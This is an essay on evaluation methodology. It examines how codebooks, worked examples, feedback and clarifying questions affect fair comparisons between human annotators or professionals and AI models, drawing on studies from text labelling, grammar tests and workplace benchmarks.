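Text labelling illustrates the limits of a shared codebook well, since researchers have long used codebooks to instruct people. The best-known early comparison, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation, the practice of checking and removing social media posts. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, identifying its topic and judging whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, and workers on Mechanical Turk got the same codebook in the same words. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average.

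"Accurate" here means agreeing with research assistants whom the team had trained to apply that codebook. The researchers had originally developed the codebook for these assistants, and counted only texts on which two assistants agreed. Neither the crowd workers nor ChatGPT had this training, so the lack of it alone doesn't explain the gap. But it does narrow the claim, because the study measured how well each side could reproduce the assistants' reading from a written text.

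Some of the codebook's rules are easy to miss. For example, a tweet that a platform had marked as "disputed" counted as irrelevant, because it was an example of moderated content and didn't discuss moderation. Someone skimming the codebook would probably label it relevant. ChatGPT received the codebook in a new session for every tweet, whereas a worker going through many tweets may have relied on memory. The workers also had a financial reason to hurry if they were paid per tweet, as is usual on Mechanical Turk.

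ChatGPT also received some extra preparation. Gilardi and colleagues deliberately avoided writing instructions specially for it, but "after testing several variations" they chose to enter tweets one at a time, with a short request after the codebook. In the methods section, they don't report how many variations they tested or how they compared them. They apparently ran no matching trials of the crowd workers' task. Testing variations only for ChatGPT would be a mild form of prompt selection, and nothing suggests that it produced most of the 25 points.

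Critics objected more strongly to the human side of these comparisons. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, argued that such studies had skipped the usual precautions for crowd work, such as monitoring quality and combining many people's answers. They ran a much more careful process on a different task, in which the abstracts of 200 medical papers were split into 3,177 pieces and each was labelled as background, purpose, method, finding or other.

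Workers did a paid qualification task, in which they watched a tutorial video, read the instructions and labelled an abstract. The researchers then released the 200 abstracts in four batches of 50. After each batch, one researcher labelled ten abstracts, compared the workers' answers with those labels and with the majority answer, and barred people who seemed careless. The researchers collected 20 labels per piece on each of two versions of the web page, 127,080 labels in all. They designed the newer page using a separate set of 200 papers, which is a proper use of development items.

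A biomedical expert who had helped write the original instructions supplied the correct answers. Simple majority votes matched the expert's answers on only 44.2% or 47.7% of the pieces, depending on the page. The best crowd pipeline matched 81.5%, GPT-4 matched 83.6%, and a computer scientist who knew the labelling scheme well matched 85.9%.

It would be tempting to read the rise from 44% to 81.5% as the benefit of explaining the task properly. But the workers behind both numbers had the same video, instructions and qualification task. The difference comes from what the researchers did with the answers afterwards. These are the results for the page that produced the 81.5%:

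| Way of combining the labels | All workers | Without anyone ever barred |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.2% | 49.0% |
| One-coin Dawid–Skene | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| MACE | 79.8% | 80.7% |

The one-coin Dawid–Skene method estimates how reliable each worker is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. It starts with provisional answers, scores the workers against them, recalculates the answers with the new weights and repeats. MACE also estimates which workers are answering without regard to the text. MACE came close to the best result even with all workers included, so it had evidently identified most of the careless ones.

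Most individual workers were right only 20–30% of the time, barely better than picking one of five labels at random. That looks more like inattention than confusion about a few difficult rules, since the computer scientist did well with the same scheme. No group worked without the video or with shorter instructions, so we can't tell how much either one helped. Comparing the two web pages is the closest thing to a test of presentation, but different groups of workers used them. The better pipeline used the page with colour-coded answers and a time lock against hasty submissions, while the best result from the plainer page was 67.5%.

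He and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full written instructions for workers and made one important change, adding the whole abstract, which the workers could already see. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had done poorly on this task with a prompt that left out the rest of the abstract. The prompt had no equivalent of the video, so only the workers got anything the video explained beyond the written text. The prompt also kept a suggestion to look up unfamiliar terms, which GPT-4 couldn't do in this set-up.

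The researchers also used the correct answers to refine prompts and to choose among ways of excluding workers and combining labels. Because the test items were partly used for development, both final scores are probably a little too high. The crowd may have benefited more, since its 81.5% is the best of 48 combinations of page, exclusion rule and method of combining labels, but it still scored slightly below GPT-4.

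### What a clearer codebook changes

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models from 2023. Nakamura and colleagues used 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three authors, all doctoral students, independently labelled 100 texts from each of the 14 studies. They checked whether models agreed with them as closely as they agreed with each other, rather than treating one set of human labels as the truth.

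The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one label is rare. On the climate task, pairs of coders agreed on 87% of the passages, but alpha was only 0.43, because most passages were a clear No and coders would often have agreed by chance.

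In the seven studies where people agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and those same models 0.29 to 0.44. The worst case was finding emotional language in parliamentary speeches. The three coders had identical instructions, but any two of them agreed on only 53% of the speeches, about what they would get by tossing coins. If a researcher had treated one coder's labels as the correct answers, a model could have looked incompetent however well it read the speeches.

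The coders had no training and did not discuss difficult texts, because training and discussion would have given them information the models lacked. This follows the standard of equal information but weakens the human baseline. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The information was still not perfectly equal, since the coders had read the original articles in full while preparing the codebooks.

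Researchers in one study tested whether a better explanation helped people and models judge if advice to American leaders during Cold War crises was mainly about an opponent's politics or about military matters. The revised codebook had clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more with the coders, several at 0.54 to 0.64.

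This is much better evidence for the value of clear instructions than the crowd pipeline's 81.5%, but it probably overstates the effect. The coders had already labelled the same 100 texts once, and one of the three had written the new codebook. The models' improvement may also come partly from more consistent human labels, which would raise agreement even if a model's answers stayed the same. In a separate test that avoids the problem of practice, the researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to one codebook or the other, and the clearer version improved their work too. But the 165 workers were spread over 15 codebooks, so each group had only about 11 people.

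Crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students less than the models did, even though all of them had the same codebooks. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to weaker incentives to pay attention. The codebooks' format may also have contributed, because the researchers had based their template on advice about writing prompts for language models. The template included an assigned role, a list of keywords, a summary of the original article and an instruction to reason step by step. A political scientist can skip the parts that aren't useful, but someone labelling 20 texts for a small payment may not read the whole codebook. The researchers found that the explicit rules mattered more for the models than extras such as the assigned role, so a shorter codebook for people might have worked about as well.

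The clearer codebook made two of the smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agree less with people. The models may have been unable to apply the extra rules consistently. An evaluator who compares people with a small model should therefore write a short and a long version of the instructions, with the same rules in each, and pilot both versions on the people and the model.

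## Giving both sides worked examples

Even a clear codebook doesn't settle every case, so researchers often add worked examples to the instructions. Giving these examples to only the people or only the models can change which group does better. This probably happened in the dispute over nested grammar, where the people, but not the models, had practice and feedback.

The test used sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". The verb "are" has to agree with "keys", and "holds" with "man". The inner verb, "holds", is harder to get right because the plural nouns "keys" and "cabinets" make "hold" tempting.

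In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested 61 Italian psychology students. Each student read 540 sentences on a screen, at two words a second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Each of the two sessions began with 40 practice sentences that covered every type in the test but used different vocabulary. After every sentence, the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato…" ("Too bad…"). The students made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but stayed above chance. The language model, a small network trained on Wikipedia, fell below chance. The researchers called the comparison fair because such sentences are rare both in the model's training text and in ordinary language. That argument covers what each side had encountered before the experiment, but not the practice the students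 received during it.

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) then tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in English. The models were almost perfect on short versions such as "The keys that the man holds are red". With three more words before the inner verb, all four fell below chance when the nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in the example above. The models were given no instructions or examples, only each sentence up to the verb, and the researchers checked which verb form got the higher probability. The paper tested no people, so the "Unlike Humans" in its title relies on results from the trained Italian students.

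In 2023, Andrew Lampinen ran the test on Chinchilla, a much larger model, and put several example sentences before each item. According to Millière and Rathkopf, he meant these to match the orientation the students had received. With the examples, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the students had seen. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière reports that Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers. Even after training, the students seem to have scored near chance on the first few hard sentences, so practice during the test may account for part of their final score.

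Lampinen's result is strong evidence that models of this type can handle such sentences, but weaker evidence that Chinchilla handles them better than people do. The students had to catch mistakes while the words flashed by, whereas Chinchilla only had to rate one verb as more likely than another, with the examples still in its prompt. It is unclear whether examples would have helped GPT-2 enough for it to succeed. But size alone probably doesn't explain Chinchilla's success, because GPT-3, which is even larger, had failed to beat chance on the same kind of sentence in a public benchmark.

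### What an example shows

An example can show a test-taker several things at once. On the climate task, these could be:

- *Answer format:* the answer is "Yes" or "No", with no explanation.
- *Intended reading:* the question is how the speaker presents climate change, whatever the reader thinks of it.
- *Label boundaries:* a speech about a drowning island can be a Yes without the word "security".
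- *Solution method:* find the words about danger, then check that they refer to climate change.

The format and the intended reading are rarely part of the ability being tested, so both sides should get the examples they need to understand them. The boundaries are often a convention that the researchers invented, which even a very able test-taker could not guess. Showing the solution method is riskier. In mathematics, finding a method is much of the ability, and someone who solves a problem after reading the solution to a similar one may only be showing that they can follow a method. The evaluator can still provide such examples, but should then claim only that the test-taker can solve these problems after being shown how.

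The same worked example can help a model more than a person, or the reverse. A model may need the example to learn an answer format that people can see on the screen, while people may need a few tries to get used to the controls.

In some tests, the examples are part of the question rather than preparation for it. The task in a ConceptARC puzzle, for instance, is to work out a rule from pairs of grids, so those pairs don't belong in the examples row of an effort record.

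Lampinen's examples are harder to classify. They indicated the kind of text that would follow, but they also repeated the sentence pattern, so a critic could say that Chinchilla learned the construction from them. The same criticism applies to the students' practice sentences.

### What examples do for models

Early text-labelling studies often added examples only for the model. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2024) extended the ChatGPT study by Gilardi and colleagues to more models and tasks. Models and crowd workers got identically worded instructions. In a few-shot version, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-1 also got two examples per label, each with an explanation, which would make 28 examples for the task with 14 labels. The paper describes no such addition for the workers. The researchers concluded that it was better to use labelled texts for fine-tuning (further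 training of the model). These models are now obsolete, and newer ones respond to examples differently.

On mathematics problems, examples mostly affect the format of a capable model's answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025), eight worked solutions seemed to raise scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. But the scoring script took the last number in the response as the answer, while the prompt asked for the answer in a box. Models that had seen examples tended to make the answer the last number. When the researchers changed the script to read the boxed answer, the models scored highest without examples.

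Cheng and colleagues also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx". Some of the apparent benefit remained when the phrase "So the answer is" was left in, but it disappeared when they removed the phrase too. With the scoring corrected, examples still helped some older or very small models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, to reason better. In a comparison with people, an evaluator using the original scoring script could have mistaken a formatting problem for worse reasoning.

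Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can do worse with examples. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The examples for each question were the most similar ones found in a collection of 114,000 solved problems. One example lowered accuracy on AIME by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on GPQA were smaller, at 4–8% with three examples.

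In one case, the model had to choose chairs in a row so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides. The worked example was about forbidden pairs of neighbours, and the model wrongly barred any two chosen chairs from being next to each other. Wang and colleagues got better results by having models compare the two problems, extract the useful ideas and then solve the new problem without the example in view. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34% to 48%. An evaluator would have to count those extra steps as a scaffold.

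*ReJump* (2025) also found that examples did not consistently improve accuracy. It gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 up to three solutions written by a reasoning model. The examples mainly changed how the models worked, for instance how they checked their steps and backtracked.

Examples are more useful when the right answer depends on a labelling convention, which it doesn't in a mathematics problem. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, asked five recent open-weight models to judge the difficulty of texts on scales with 3 to 13 levels, such as school grades. They gave the models between zero and three examples per level and measured rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts all the texts in the right order. The average correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.646 with one example per level and then plateaued. The first example added 0.080 when models answered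 directly, but only 0.016 when they used built-in reasoning.

The share of texts placed at exactly the right level kept rising with the second and third examples. This makes sense if a model can already roughly rank texts by difficulty and uses the examples to learn where the researchers set the boundaries between levels.

Long examples also cause problems. With 13 levels and three examples for each, the prompt contained 39 documents. In two of the four text collections, about a quarter of the texts to be judged were cut short in at least one prompt. Small differences in these results are also unreliable, because rerunning one set-up on other hardware changed the correlation by 0.122. The averages are more reliable, but they come from models with at most about 30 billion parameters, and the largest current models may behave differently.

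### What examples do for people

Webson and colleagues deliberately tested people zero-shot by counting only each person's first question, but many evaluators want to know what people can do once they understand the task. Three controlled or partly controlled studies of crowd workers suggest that a short training session can help a lot.

In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016), workers read news sentences and marked whether each one stated a person's nationality or where the person was born, lived or died. The official rules count only what a sentence states directly, so if it says only that someone works in a city, marking the city as their home is an error. An interactive tutorial taught these rules with practice sentences. Workers who made a mistake saw an explanation and had to correct their answer before continuing.

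Another team had earlier collected crowd labels for the same sentences without this tutorial. Liu and colleagues checked both sets of labels on a random sample of 200:

| | Earlier workers | Workers with the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Marked relations that were correct (precision) | 50% | 77% |
| Correct relations that workers marked (recall) | 70% | 78% |

Some of the improvement could have come from having better workers rather than from the tutorial. Everyone who got the tutorial also had to pass five screening questions, and the researchers later removed anyone who fell below 80% on hidden checks. The earlier team had removed careless workers too, but less strictly.

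Budak, Garrett and Sude (2021), in *Better Crowdcoding*, avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random. Everyone got short definitions of "civil" and "uncivil" and was asked to label 30 online posts as one or the other. Some also got a 572-word codebook, some practised on seven posts, some did both and some did neither. Those who practised learned after each post whether they had been right and read a detailed reason for the correct answer.

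Budak and colleagues conclude that the training improved the labels and the codebook did not. Among the 217 students, however, the differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance, so the conclusion presumably rests on the 677 workers from Mechanical Turk. The researchers' own coders had used the same codebook, but they had also discussed their disagreements with each other, which may be how they learned to apply it.

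Examples can also teach a method. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, gave workers questions that took several web searches to answer. They assigned them in rotation to five kinds of preparation:

| Preparation | Correct answers | Workers who finished at least one test question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 53% |
| Solving two practice questions | 54% | 25% |
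| Solving two, then seeing an expert's solutions | 51% | 26% |
| Reading an expert's solutions to two questions | 61% | 52% |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 44% |

Many more people gave up when they had to solve practice questions first, and those who stayed may have been unusually capable or patient. The fairest comparison is between people who had no preparation and people who read two solutions, because about the same share of each group stayed. These two groups differed by 13 percentage points. The people who read solutions also spent longer on each test question and described their searches more fully, so the examples may have shown them how much effort to make as well as how to search.

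The two practice groups did about equally well, so seeing the expert's solution after trying a question had no clear benefit. This is consistent with the studies of labelling, because feedback there corrected a misunderstanding that would otherwise recur on the next item, while every search question needed a different route to the answer.

An evaluator who gives worked solutions to both people and a reasoning model could therefore help the people and hurt the model. The evidence comes from different tasks, but it is a good reason to test how examples affect each side before assuming that giving them to both is fair.

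### Choosing the examples

People's patience usually limits how many examples an evaluator can use. Doroudi and colleagues piloted one, two and three worked solutions, and settled on two after some workers found three unreasonable. Short posts are less tiring, so Budak and colleagues could use seven. The model should get the same number as the people if the aim is equal information. To get the best result on each side, the evaluator can instead use development items to choose the number separately for each.

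The choice of items matters at least as much. Alizadeh and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label and explain each candidate example, and kept only those where its label matched the human one. This removes explanations that lead to the wrong answer, but also the cases that the model mislabels. Liu and colleagues instead used a preliminary experiment to choose screening questions that workers were likely to get wrong if they had misunderstood the rules. A study that combined both methods would teach people about their own mistakes but give the model only examples it had already labeled correctly.

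The mix of labels in the examples can also mislead participants. In Budak and colleagues' study, five of the seven practice posts were uncivil but only half of the test posts were, so participants could have inferred that most posts were uncivil. Wang and colleagues instead searched for a new example for every test item. Participants would need the same search results to be on equal terms with the model.

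Explaining the answer to a worked example is useful when the label depends on a convention, because a bare answer may leave a test-taker guessing which feature of the text mattered. Both sides should get the same explanation, but neither should get one that reveals a method the test is supposed to measure.

In a practice session, people commit to an answer and then find out whether it was wrong. A prompt with solved examples lacks this feedback, a difference that is easy to overlook. The evaluator can give a model the same feedback by asking for its answer, telling it the correct one and keeping the exchange in the prompt. Feedback on the test items should go to both the people and the model, or to neither. Lakretz and colleagues gave students feedback after each of the 540 sentences, which let the students keep learning throughout the test.

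Finally, people should be able to see the examples and the rules throughout the test, as the model can. Liu and colleagues let workers open the definitions at any time. In Budak and colleagues' study, people with the codebook could see a summary of it above each post, and examples appeared when they moved the mouse over the summary.

The effort record should also include the development items used to choose the examples. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 sets of eight examples on 100 labelled passages and keeps the set with the best score. The model has then benefited from 100 labelled answers, although its prompt contains eight. If the participants were given the first eight examples found, with no such testing, reporting "eight examples each" would leave out a large difference in effort.

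The examples must also be kept out of the test. Thieffry and Martinc divided each text collection into five parts and, when testing on one part, took the examples from the other four. This way, no text serves as an example for itself, though a text can be an example in one round and a test item in another. With people, setting aside a separate pool of examples is simpler.

### A matched plan for eight examples

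Here is a plan for the climate task, with invented numbers:

1. Set aside 48 passages as development items. Use only passages on which the three trained coders agree.
2. Ask 12 people to label them without examples, and run the model on them 12 times.
3. Choose the four passages that people most often got wrong and the four that the model most often got wrong, with two Yes and two No answers in each group. If a passage qualifies for both groups, use it once and take the next hardest. If the model made too few mistakes, fill its places with other passages that people found difficult.
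4. Write a reason of one or two sentences for each answer, based on the specification.
5. Recruit new participants for the test. Have them and the model answer each example before they see the correct answer and the reason.
6. Keep all eight examples, with answers and reasons, beside every test passage for the participants. Put the model's whole practice conversation before every test passage, and start a new session each time.
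7. Give nobody feedback on the test passages.

One of the examples could be:

> "Within our children's lifetime, the sea will cover our islands. We ask this Assembly to act now, while we still have a country to save."
>
> *Yes.* The speaker describes a threat to the country's survival and calls for urgent action. The word "security" isn't necessary.

Researchers should pay participants for the practice, which might take five to ten minutes. They should not exclude anyone for mistakes in it, since the examples were chosen to be difficult.

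If the budget allows, a random half of the participants should skip the examples, and the model should take the test both with and without them. This would show whether the examples helped the people, the model, both or neither. For both sides, the effort record would list eight examples with reasons and feedback, chosen in one round from 48 labelled passages. It would also list the pilot, with 12 people for the human side and 12 runs for the model.

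## Answering questions and revising instructions

Even carefully chosen examples leave some test-takers confused. Evaluators can clear up the confusion in three ways:

- *Answering a question.* Someone labelling the climate speeches asks whether a hurricane counts as a security threat, and the evaluator replies. This helps only the person who asked.
- *Correcting a misunderstanding.* The participant asks nothing but labels a hurricane speech wrongly, and the evaluator explains the mistake. This helps the same person on later speeches.
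- *Revising the instructions.* The evaluator adds a sentence about hurricanes to the text. This helps everyone who takes the test afterwards.

People can ask questions if somebody is there to answer, and they remember corrections. A model usually starts afresh on every item, so evaluators clarify the task for it almost entirely by revising the prompt. A developer who reads a model's wrong answers, notices a misreading and adds a line to the prompt has corrected a misunderstanding for every later run, though evaluators may not think of this as clarification.

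*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of office work, in which graders compare a model's documents with those of experienced professionals. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers then wrote a long prompt telling the model to avoid an unusual hyphen character, turn every page into an image and look for mistakes. The black squares disappeared, and the share of bad PowerPoint files fell to 64%. The researchers also credit the prompt with raising GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, although they improved the scaffold at the same time.

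Researchers often don't revise the instructions they give people. Even He and colleagues, who checked their workers' answers after every batch, used the checks to bar careless workers. Researchers seem to attribute a model's errors to the prompt but a participant's errors to the participant. There are exceptions, such as Nakamura and colleagues, who rewrote their codebook for both models and people.

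### Revising guidelines step by step

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, made this kind of revision systematic. Their models had to find the names of diseases, chemicals, genes and the like in summaries of medical papers. Human experts had already labelled these texts under detailed written guidelines. New annotators on such projects usually label a few documents, compare their labels with the correct ones, and then either get more training or prompt a revision of the guidelines. Kim and colleagues treat revising guidelines for a model as equivalent to this training. Their procedure is a loop:

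1. The model labels ten development documents under the current guidelines.
2. A script compares its labels with the experts'. The model must mark exactly the right words and choose the right type.
3. If the score is below 0.9, the script groups the errors by the label the model gave and the label it should have given, and picks the largest group.
4. The model sees errors from that group beside cases it got right, and explains what distinguishes them.
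5. It turns the explanation into one general rule, including when the rule does not apply.
6. It inserts the rule into the guidelines, under orders not to change the result for cases it already gets right.
7. It labels the ten documents again. The loop ends when the score reaches 0.9 or a revision fails to raise it, and the researchers discard a revision that didn't help.

In one run, GPT-5 at first missed seven mentions of the type "disease class". One sentence described a family with "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature", and the model marked none of the three. The new rule was to mark each item in such a list. Missed mentions of that type fell from seven to one, and five errors of another type disappeared. But the model now marked "copper accumulation" in a sentence about Wilson's disease, a phrase it had correctly left unmarked before.

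The researchers then tested the guidelines on 100 other documents from each of three collections. The score, called F1, combines precision and recall, which Liu and colleagues reported separately for their crowd workers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With the original guidelines, for example, GPT-5 had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.68 on the NCBI Disease collection, which gives an F1 of 0.73.

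| Collection | Model | No guidelines | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED (six types of term) | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
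| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the models the original guidelines. Revising them raised the score in all nine cases, but usually by only 0.01 to 0.03. Four of the nine gains were statistically significant, three of them barely. The fourth, for GPT-5 on BioRED, was larger and very unlikely to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ten documents are a small basis for new rules, because a common type of error may not occur in them. But two rounds of revision with GPT-5 on BioRED cost only about $4 and took roughly half an hour.

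Only models used the revised guidelines, so the comparison with training people is only an analogy. Suppose an evaluator compared GPT-5 under the revised guidelines with new annotators who had read only the originals. The model would have benefited from corrections on ten documents that the annotators never received. The evaluator could correct this by giving the annotators the revised text, or by having them label the same ten documents and go over their mistakes.

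Correcting people directly may work better, because rules written by a model can be hard for people to read. Kim and colleagues asked for rules that would also suit human annotators, but the rule about lists was headed "Annotate coordinated headless phenotype/pathology complements as DiseaseClass".

### What people remember and a model has to read

The same three researchers and two others had tried an earlier version of this method on GPT-4o. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) point out that human annotators absorb the feedback they get in training, whereas a model needs it in writing. After a training session, an annotator may know how to handle dozens of cases that the guidelines never mention, and a model given only the guidelines gets none of what people learned in the session. The researchers argue that if annotators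 need training at all, the guidelines must be incomplete.

They used five sample documents from the NCBI Disease collection and got these scores:

| What GPT-4o received | F1 |
|---|---|
| A short description of the task | 0.36 |
| The original guidelines | 0.46 |
| Guidelines that a model had revised | 0.50 |
| Guidelines that a human expert had revised, using the model's report on the errors | 0.58 |

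The human expert's version gave a much higher F1 than the model's revision on disease names that modify another noun, as in "breast cancer families" (0.51 versus 0.12), but a lower one on phrases that name several diseases at once (0.07 versus 0.24). A revision that raises the average score can therefore lower the score on part of the task.

Some of GPT-4o's remaining errors came from conventions that are almost impossible to guess. The collection's creators used two medical reference works to decide what counted as a disease, including a list of subject headings called MeSH. MeSH treats "tumor" as a synonym of a disease term, so the correct answer is to mark it, but GPT-4o often didn't. GPT-4o also treated MD as the abbreviation for myotonic dystrophy, but the texts use DM. An annotator who had worked with MeSH might know both conventions without training, while an ordinary participant would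 probably make the same mistakes as GPT-4o.

Writing down what people learned in training does not always help a model much. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) uses 263 comments in which people explained their judgements about possible security flaws in software. Four annotators had labelled whether each comment mentioned, for example, a line number or a possible attack. They first agreed on the names of the labels, then wrote definitions, then reviewed each other's work and discussed their disagreements.

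The researchers gave four models a written counterpart to each stage: the names, then the definitions with examples, then the comments on which people had disagreed. Only the definitions improved results markedly, and not for every label. Even then, the models were not reliable enough to replace an annotator. The disputed comments may have helped little because the researchers tested that prompt only on comments that people had agreed about. Annotators may also learn more from arguing about a difficult case than a model does from reading the outcome.

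### Tasks with a client

Longer jobs often involve asking questions. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can build AI agents for a business. One of its seven tasks is to build an agent that checks suppliers' invoices and flags suspicious ones. The client never states the full rule for flagging an invoice, and the sample data contain no examples of several kinds of fault, so the builder has to ask.

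The client is a language model playing a business user. It has the company's policies and the criteria for success, describes the job in broad terms and reveals details only when asked. Two people attempted each task and could question the same simulated client. The conditions were similar but not identical:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the client | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sample data and systems | Available | Available |
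| Time | About four hours, not strictly enforced | At most three hours |
| Other limits | No access to the benchmark's own code | 40 turns, plus 50 for a coding assistant |
| AI help | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | None beyond its own scaffold |

The main comparison was with Claude Opus 4.8, averaged over three successful attempts at each task. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Task | People's scores | Share of requirements each person learned | Opus 4.8's average score |
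|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 92%, 92% | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.74, 0.46 | 60%, 33% | 0.64 |
| Reviewing contracts | 0.66, 0.43 | 100%, 100% | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.64, 0.43 | 88%, 88% | 0.70 |
| Handling flight bookings | 0.68, 0.56 | 100%, 90% | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about customer records | 0.70, 0.51 | Unknown, 100% | 0.65 |
| Supporting bank customers | 0.21, 0.09 | 92%, 46% | 0.09 |

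The better of the two people beat the model on every task except slides. On average, people learned 83% of the requirements from the client, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Claude Opus 5, the best model on this measure. People returned to the client throughout the job, typically more than 20 times, while the model tended to ask its questions first and then build.

There is only weak evidence that people won because they asked more questions. Across all the models, attempts that uncovered more of the requirements scored higher, but among models of similar ability the relationship was weak or even slightly negative. Much of the overall relationship may therefore reflect that stronger models both ask more and build better. The number of questions is also a poor guide to how much of the requirements an attempt uncovers or how well it scores. On the invoice task, one person went back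 to the client 26 times and the other 5 times, but both learned 92% of the requirements and scored 0.99.

The participants could use Opus 4.8 themselves, so the study compares a person working with the model against the model working alone. It is therefore better evidence of what a person adds than of how well people do unaided. It is also weak evidence about the typical professional, because only two people did each task and their scores often differed by 0.2.

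Asking questions also can't recover a rule the client doesn't know. Srivastava and colleagues had a model check whether the correct answers followed from the written policies. It found that they did for 59 of the 60 invoices but only 28 of the 50 contracts, though some of the failures may be the checking model's mistakes. This could help explain why both people scored only 0.66 and 0.43 on the contract task even though they had learned all the listed requirements.

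### What the professionals already knew

Two of the best-known comparisons with professionals did not let the AI ask questions. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects for *Remote Labor Index*, such as product animations, floor plans and small video games. In 2025, evaluators judged the best agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for its newest model.

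Most of the freelancers had done the work for paying clients before the benchmark existed. Mazeika and colleagues don't report whether the freelancers had asked those clients questions, though freelancers presumably can on an ordinary job. The freelancers then gave the researchers the brief and the files, and the researchers asked them about anything unclear or missing. The researchers also excluded work that requires talking to a client, such as tutoring, and edited the briefs to include everything necessary.

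The agents received the finished brief, the files, a list of acceptable file formats and the instruction "Do not ask any questions." They therefore benefited from the researchers' questions but could not ask their own. A freelancer could have shown a client a first sketch and learned that the client disliked it.

The ban probably made little difference to the 2025 scores. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7%, and one agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. No client could have prevented these failures by answering questions. The ban may matter more for newer agents, which presumably make fewer such obvious mistakes and fail more often on matters of taste.

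In GDPval, experts from 44 occupations built the tasks from their own work, so they already knew the context. An accountant who turns an old assignment into a test task, for example, knows why the client wanted the report and which spreadsheet matters. The models got a written request and any reference files, with no chance to ask for more. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to put all the context into the request. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average, checking, among other things, whether a colleague in the same occupation could do it from the information given. The graders later rated 89% of the requests as well specified and 8% as too vague.

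To test how much the context mattered, the researchers also cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find certain data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. No experts attempted the shortened tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have coped better. Experts would probably have done worse too, especially on tasks they hadn't written.

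Both benchmarks compare a professional who knew the job with an agent that got a carefully edited summary of it. This comparison is reasonable for testing whether an agent can match finished professional work from a good brief. It is weaker evidence about whether agents are worse or better than professionals given the same information. To test that, evaluators could give the agent's brief to a second professional who has never seen the job, and let either both or neither of them ask questions.

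### A clarification protocol

Evaluators can keep clarification equal with a few rules, which they should settle before the test:

1. *Write a fixed answer sheet.* Base it on the task specification and on questions and errors from the pilot. Number the answers, and include a standard reply for anything the sheet doesn't cover, such as "Please use the instructions and your best judgement."
2. *Have one person answer everybody.* This person replies in writing and copies the answers from the sheet. Two helpers would explain things differently, and a spoken answer can give hints through tone of voice.
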